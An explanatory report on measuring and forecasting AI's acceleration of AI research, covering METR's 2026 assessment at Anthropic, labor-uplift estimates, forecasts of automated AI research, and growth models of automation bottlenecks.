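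That breakdown could matter a lot, because Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, a researcher who worked 250 days a year would use almost $6 million of computing without adding to the headcount.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because the others can offset each one's weaknesses. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, because companies may not want competitors to see their figures. Outsiders can estimate some figures, such as the number of researchers and how companies divide their computing power, from public sources. Time use is harder to measure because researchers would have to record it or let software do so.

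Epoch AI suggests sorting companies' internal AI logs by task, with categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". If most requests were for experiment code, people would probably still be choosing the experiments. If researchers also asked AI what to run next, the company would need to record how often they followed the advice and whether the experiments AI chose turned out better than their own.

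## How much has partial automation sped up AI research?

Most ways of measuring automation inside an AI company require data that only the company has. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its data. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. AI was already doing much of Anthropic's research by then, but far from all of it. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

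### What METR found at Anthropic

The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment.

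The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and the old ones become too easy. The index instead uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. In its simplest form, a model with ability A gets this share of the questions right on a benchmark with difficulty D:

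1 / (1 + e^−(A−D))

A model that gets half of a benchmark's questions right has an ability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. If some models have taken both an old and a new benchmark, their results put the two on the same scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Analysts detect acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

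METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in roughly two years at the earlier rate. But other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make Anthropic's scores a better measure of real progress.

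METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

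In August, Anthropic publicly described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the company's private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still plausibly too low for the true figure to be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

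### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

AI has to more than double what researchers get done to double overall progress, because their labor is only one input. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate the labor uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what human researchers get done in a given time. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

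The calculation starts with the two sources of better models, which are more training compute and better software, meaning algorithms and designs that get more out of the same compute. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, software has to supply all the extra speed. If software used to account for a share s of progress and now improves x times as fast, overall progress is

s × x + (1 − s)

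times as fast as before. For this to equal 2, x has to be 3 if s is one half, or 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is from software to labor. Researchers need experiment compute, the computing power used to test their ideas, as well as time to think and write code. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the same kind of weighted product as in the 2003 model of routine and nonroutine work:

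x = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here L and C are the factors by which labor and experiment compute exceed their old trends, and a is labor's share. If the two inputs matter equally (a = 0.5) and experiment compute stays on its old trend (C = 1), then L = x², so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that at the old pace, research gets 1.5 times as hard each year (an invented figure), and that normal growth in staff and computing exactly makes up for this. If software then improves 2.5 times as fast for four months, researchers use up ten months' worth of ideas but get only four months of that growth, so research ends up about 22% harder than the growth can make up for. Because output rises only with the square root of labor, making up the difference takes 50% more labor, which raises the necessary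 uplift from 6.25 to 9.4. Cotra estimates about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. Hiring ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would have to coordinate and some of their work has to happen in sequence.

The result is very sensitive to the weight of experiment compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives compute a share of 0.45, but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows the labor uplift needed in each case, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

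| Compute's share | Software improves 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

In April 2026, Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff reported an uplift of 4 at the time. Greenblatt was very skeptical of Anthropic's estimate because he thought an uplift of about 5 would be enough.

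The uncertainty in METR's measurement also greatly affects how much labor uplift is needed. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and labor and compute matter equally, an overall speedup of 1.4 needs a labor uplift of 2.6, while a speedup of 2.9 needs about 15. Cobb-Douglas assumes that enough labor can always make up for scarce compute. If labor and compute are stronger complements than that, doubling the pace of progress would take even more labor, or no amount would be enough.

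### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic has published much larger figures about its engineers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen as well:

| What the figure measures | When | Increase |
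|---|---|---|
| Output with AI compared with no AI, median estimate of 130 research staff | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April–June 2026 | 8 times |
| Uplift from internal models, informal staff reports cited by Cotra | November 2026 | About 12 times |
| Pace of progress on AECI, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 times |

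Bottlenecks could explain much of the difference. In an analysis he describes as his own opinion, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates how much eight times as much code would speed up research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else. With Cobb-Douglas, the labor uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Under Cotra's assumption that labor and compute matter equally, software would improve 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, overall progress would be only about 1.45 times as fast, even with every line of code as useful as before.

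The staff reports can be consistent with METR's estimate too. By the same calculation, a labor uplift of 12 makes overall progress 2.6 times as fast, or 2.2 times as fast if ideas have become harder to find by the same amount as in the earlier example.

Anthropic has already met some of these bottlenecks. As engineers produced more code, human review started to hold them back. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even nontechnical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced, so employees started building tools to monitor the agents instead. AI can take over some of the review. In a test on past changes, an automated reviewer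 would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai.

The amount of code is also evidence about how tightly research tasks depend on each other. If coding and other research had to happen in fixed proportions, and coding took half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could only double the other work by spending all their time on it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, producing eight times the code would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5. His estimate of the labor uplift hardly changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, because a lower elasticity requires a larger speedup in coding, which frees more time for everything else.

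### How the figures could be inflated

This conclusion depends on the new code being as good as the old. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's first trial with developers, those who used AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines of code per task, though this central estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the amount of useful code has grown 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. With both adjustments, the estimated labor uplift falls to about 2.

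Some of the code may be worth very little. Kwa says METR's staff generate things they would never write by hand, such as a visual map of all the dependencies in a project. Other extra work is more useful. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labor would exaggerate their value to the company. Kwa estimates that the overall uplift from coding agents is about 2.5.

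The staff estimates are even harder to interpret. The March poll asked employees about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude such extra work, but Anthropic still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4. In April, Greenblatt guessed that it was only about 1.55. Redwood Research points out that employees might have understood "productivity uplift" differently. A fourfold uplift could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that losing AI would be as bad as losing three quarters of everyone's working hours. The first can be true without the second, because people choose different work when they have AI.

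The agreement between Cotra's estimate of 10 and the staff reports of 12 is weak evidence for either. Cotra's estimate depends on a guess about how much weight to give compute, and the staff reports are informal estimates of speedup, which people tend to overestimate. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a different survey as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI R&D. Sixteen employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR criticized this survey in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which reported that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined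 as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling out a dangerous level of capability. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the employees who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI R&D, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

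METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and finer answer choices. It also objected to the reasoning behind the survey, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up a lot.

### Other reasons progress could have sped up

METR's assessment covers only one company. If other companies sped up less, that alone could have lowered the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic may also have been catching up. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, suggested this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd also suggested that the company might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. That would bring future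 progress forward, but Anthropic could not keep up that pace.

A single jump can look like a steeper trend if most of the later scores come soon after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a step up at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress could explain the public models' scores. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and those kept rising too fast for a single jump to explain. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before also fit quite well. On that reading, research has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

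The pace of progress can also nearly double without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI agents could do very little research then. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of this earlier one. But a similar change in training methods could have contributed to the recent acceleration. Hiring may also have helped. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment, two named hiring as one of the largest causes, according to dprkay. Another favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

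AECI also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. AI agents are best at experiments with a quick, reliable score, so they may speed up progress on benchmarks more than on work that needs judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### Does partial automation change little?

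METR found that AI research at Anthropic had sped up substantially, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. This is evidence that research can speed up before AI takes over every task. Even if the true speedup is a factor of 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has added almost four months of progress to each year. At the very bottom of METR's range, AI would have added about one month, and it would still be plausible that partial automation changes little.

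Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress counts as "dramatic acceleration" if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

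The work Claude leads is probably only part of the reason. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would limit the labor uplift to about 1.35. For an uplift of 10, no more than a tenth of the original work could still take as long as before. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, AI must also be saving most of the time people used to spend on the projects they still lead.

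## How do forecasts of fully automated AI research handle the gap?

Anyone who forecasts when AI research will be fully automated has to judge how long people will keep contributing to it. Some forecasters leave this judgment to the experts they survey. Others build it into a model, as a threshold or a list of abilities that AI still lacks.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In separate questions, it asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents put the second date decades later, even though the two should nearly coincide because occupations consist of tasks.

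*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778, and compares it with one from 2022. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
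|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents may have been thinking of adoption, since employers might keep people in some jobs long after machines could do them, though this would have meant ignoring the 2023 survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". They may also have pictured tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. Or they may have expected a few unusual occupations to delay the date when all occupations could be automated.

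The 2016 answers about a single occupation count against the last two explanations. Researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but an AI researcher's job only in about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Machines that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the gap appears even for a single job that is mostly mental work and that the respondents knew well.

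Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the task question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The order of the questions seems the more likely cause, because someone who pictures a real job may remember difficulties that they would overlook when asked about "every task". When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

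Small changes in wording also had large effects on the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked only about tasks. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of the tasks people are paid for in 10 years, 90% in 25 and 99% in 50, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. If respondents to the AI Impacts survey overlooked the tasks that take longest to automate when they read "every task", that would explain part of the gap.

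Survey respondents have also greatly overestimated how long AI would take to do some well-specified tasks. In 2023, they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came less than three years later. This is a reason to expect the surveys' forecast dates for tasks to be too late, but it is weaker evidence that their dates for whole jobs are too late.

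### Extending the time horizon to a threshold

Assumptions about the gap are easier to see in forecasting models. The best known come from the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first big milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer, but it does not have to choose the experiments.

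Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the length of task that a superhuman coder would need to handle. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

In March 2025, the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the estimated doubling time was 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of working time, but his range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought the doublings might speed up, and modeled this by making each one take 10% less time than the last. At 2,000 working hours a year, the formula gives these waits, before any allowance for cost or for AI speeding up research:

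| Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,200 years | 23 | 8.7 years | 3.4 years |

If the doubling time stays the same, the choice of threshold can move the date by five years. If the doublings speed up, it moves the date by only one year, and the AI reaches every possible threshold within 45 months (4.5/0.1).

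This method represents most of the gap between tasks and jobs with a single number. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six months on real work, measured against the best human engineers. He raised it to 10 years on METR's tasks to allow for differences between those tasks and real work, and between METR's testers and top engineers. That twentyfold allowance, which he judged rather than measured, adds about 19 months to the forecast.

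Reliability makes the threshold even harder to choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon would be years or decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. A forecaster could therefore conclude that AI has already passed the threshold or is far from it, depending on the success rate they require.

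### Adding up the missing abilities

The other method in *Timelines Forecast*, called "benchmarks and gaps", splits this single number into parts. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with automatic scores that people work on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in scores and expected AI to match the best people on it in 2026. They then estimated how many more months it would take AI to gain each ability that RE-Bench doesn't test, at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same:

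| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Knowing the AI company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
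| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

(Median estimates, in months.)

The largest disagreement is about working without clear feedback, which also separates many benchmark tasks from jobs. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a response to the forecast, roughly accepts the predicted date for a top score on RE-Bench but argues that an AI with that score might still be very far from a working superhuman coder.

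To illustrate with invented delays, suppose AI reaches the top score in January 2027 and then needs four months to learn to handle large codebases, eight to work with weak feedback and two to run parallel projects. The superhuman coder arrives 14 months later, in March 2028. If AI meanwhile makes research 1.4 times as fast, the wait shrinks to 10 months, ending in November 2027. *Timelines Forecast* allows for this kind of speedup, but Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug that had exaggerated it and moved their model's median date by about nine months.

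The delays in the example add up only if AI gains the abilities one after another. If the same improvements in training advance all three at once, the total delay is only as long as the longest of the three, and the date is September 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic try to avoid double counting by making each milestone include all the earlier ones, so each estimate covers only the time still needed after AI has passed the previous milestone. They give parallel projects little more than a month because they expect an AI that can handle long tasks and large codebases to have most of the necessary ability already.

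An ability missing from the list has the opposite effect. If AI also needed a year to learn which results to trust, the date in the example would move to March 2029. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that people keep missing abilities because they are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A respondent replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence.

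The last row of the table is meant to cover such surprises, but nobody can estimate it from data. FutureSearch's figure for that row is almost five times Jurkovic's. In April 2025, Jurkovic's overall forecast had a median of 2028, Lifland's 2030 and FutureSearch's 2033. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

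### The AI Futures Project's later model

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, has since replaced these methods. Its new model defines milestones by what an AI company would prefer, which avoids having to list every ability:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
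| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A company deciding whether it would rather lose its people or its AI would take every missing ability into account. But these milestones don't require AI to do the work without people. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still get better results from both together, so it could reach the second milestone without dismissing anyone.

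The model first used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

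They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is the uplift and U − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift (U) was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, around May 2028. The wait falls to about 10 months with Anthropic staff's uplift estimate of 4 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kokotajlo calculated from the company's surveys. It rises to almost four years with the five-month doubling time and an uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value. The method makes the threshold less important, but it relies on uplift, which is hard to measure.

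A third version of the model extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The three versions gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The same people chose the numbers for all three, so the versions are not fully independent.

The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand for things the model might leave out. Lifland moved his dates later because of possible unknown limitations and shortages of training data. Halstead cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. One of his concerns was that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth in uplift if the two are complements.

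### The move to 2027

The forecasts moved much earlier between August and November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

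The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They tried several ways of updating the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
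| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The method based on Anthropic's R&D tasks also assumes that the last tasks to be automated will follow the same trend as the earlier ones, although the last tasks may be the hardest.

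Such forecasts can change quickly depending on the evidence chosen. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measures such as benchmarks was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

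Karthik Tadepalli thinks they moved too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that more experiment compute may explain much of Anthropic's speedup, a possibility METR had not ruled out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

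Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 times.

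The OpenAI question is close to the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would require an answer of 100%. The question understates AI's total contribution because the comparison was with an older model rather than no AI. Even so, the result suggests that the milestone was further away at OpenAI than Anthropic's staff reports would imply.

### From automatable to automated

Ordinary firms can take years to adopt technology that already works, but the lag may be shorter at AI companies. CSET points out that researchers at these companies know the strengths and weaknesses of their own models and can choose tasks to suit them. They also tend to develop and test models on AI research, the work they know best. One employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

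AI companies still have to check automated research, especially before a large training run. But these checks are more likely to delay a company by months than by years, because it controls its own tools and procedures and competes with other companies that are automating too.

A company could also create a lag on purpose. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it continued throughout.

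A long lag is more plausible between the automation of AI research and the automation of other work. CSET reports that some experts expect an AI that can do AI research to be good at most other work too. Others think it would need data from each industry, or would have to learn by slow trial and error in fields such as medicine. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, so it gives people who expect a long lag elsewhere no reason to change their minds.

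### What current forecasters count as full automation

OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, about 15 months from now, according to CSET. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, they will double three or four times by then. AI might then be able to run much longer experiments, but the trend doesn't show that it will be able to choose a research direction.

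Some forecasts concern general ability instead of AI research. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. He uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower standard than matching the top experts in every field.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the panel's median dates, assuming this happens this century.

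| Forecast | What AI has to do | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Be worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Be a "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Do the mental tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
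| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Be able to do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Definitions explain only some of the differences between these forecasts. Matching top experts is in one respect harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about 20 years sooner. The panel's question covers every such occupation, so one occupation where AI fell short would delay the date. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. These factors seem too small to explain a 20-year gap, so the forecasters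 probably disagree about how AI will progress.

### Why the experts disagree

In July 2025, CSET brought together experts who disagreed in this way and found that they often had different pictures of how research works. Some expected each round of automation to help AI take over the next tasks, until people had nothing left to do. Others thought the same process would stall because each improvement would contribute too little to the next. In a third picture, based on Amdahl's law, tasks that AI never learns to do limit progress. In the fourth, which CSET calls the expanding pie, AI keeps taking over tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

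Supporters of each view can explain away evidence for the others. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one expert blames a basic limit on its intelligence, while another blames bad software that will soon improve. When AI automates more research tasks, one expert expects the trend to continue, while another thinks those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

METR's later findings at Anthropic don't settle the dispute, because they are compatible with rapid growth followed by a bottleneck. CSET suggests watching how fast AI moves from coding to running experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting the direction of research. However, evidence about the last step may be scarce until shortly before full automation.

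## Would the gap slow down a takeoff or only delay it?

If AI takes over every part of AI research except setting its direction, the people who set the direction may still limit the pace. Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies, where a few tasks that machines can't do may hold back everything else. Their models can produce either slow change or explosive growth, depending mainly on what happens to the last few tasks.

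### Growth that depends on the slowest tasks

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as the latest stage of automation. When tasks are complements, the automated ones become cheap and account for a shrinking share of spending, so growth comes to depend on the tasks that are hardest to improve. But the same model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

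Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, total output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2%. Mental work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75.

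In the past, growth continued because machines took over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, US businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth since then. However, they asked ChatGPT to estimate when each task was automated, and the results are sensitive to its answers. In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

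Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving at the usual pace for US businesses, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income means that the model no longer applies.) Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do.

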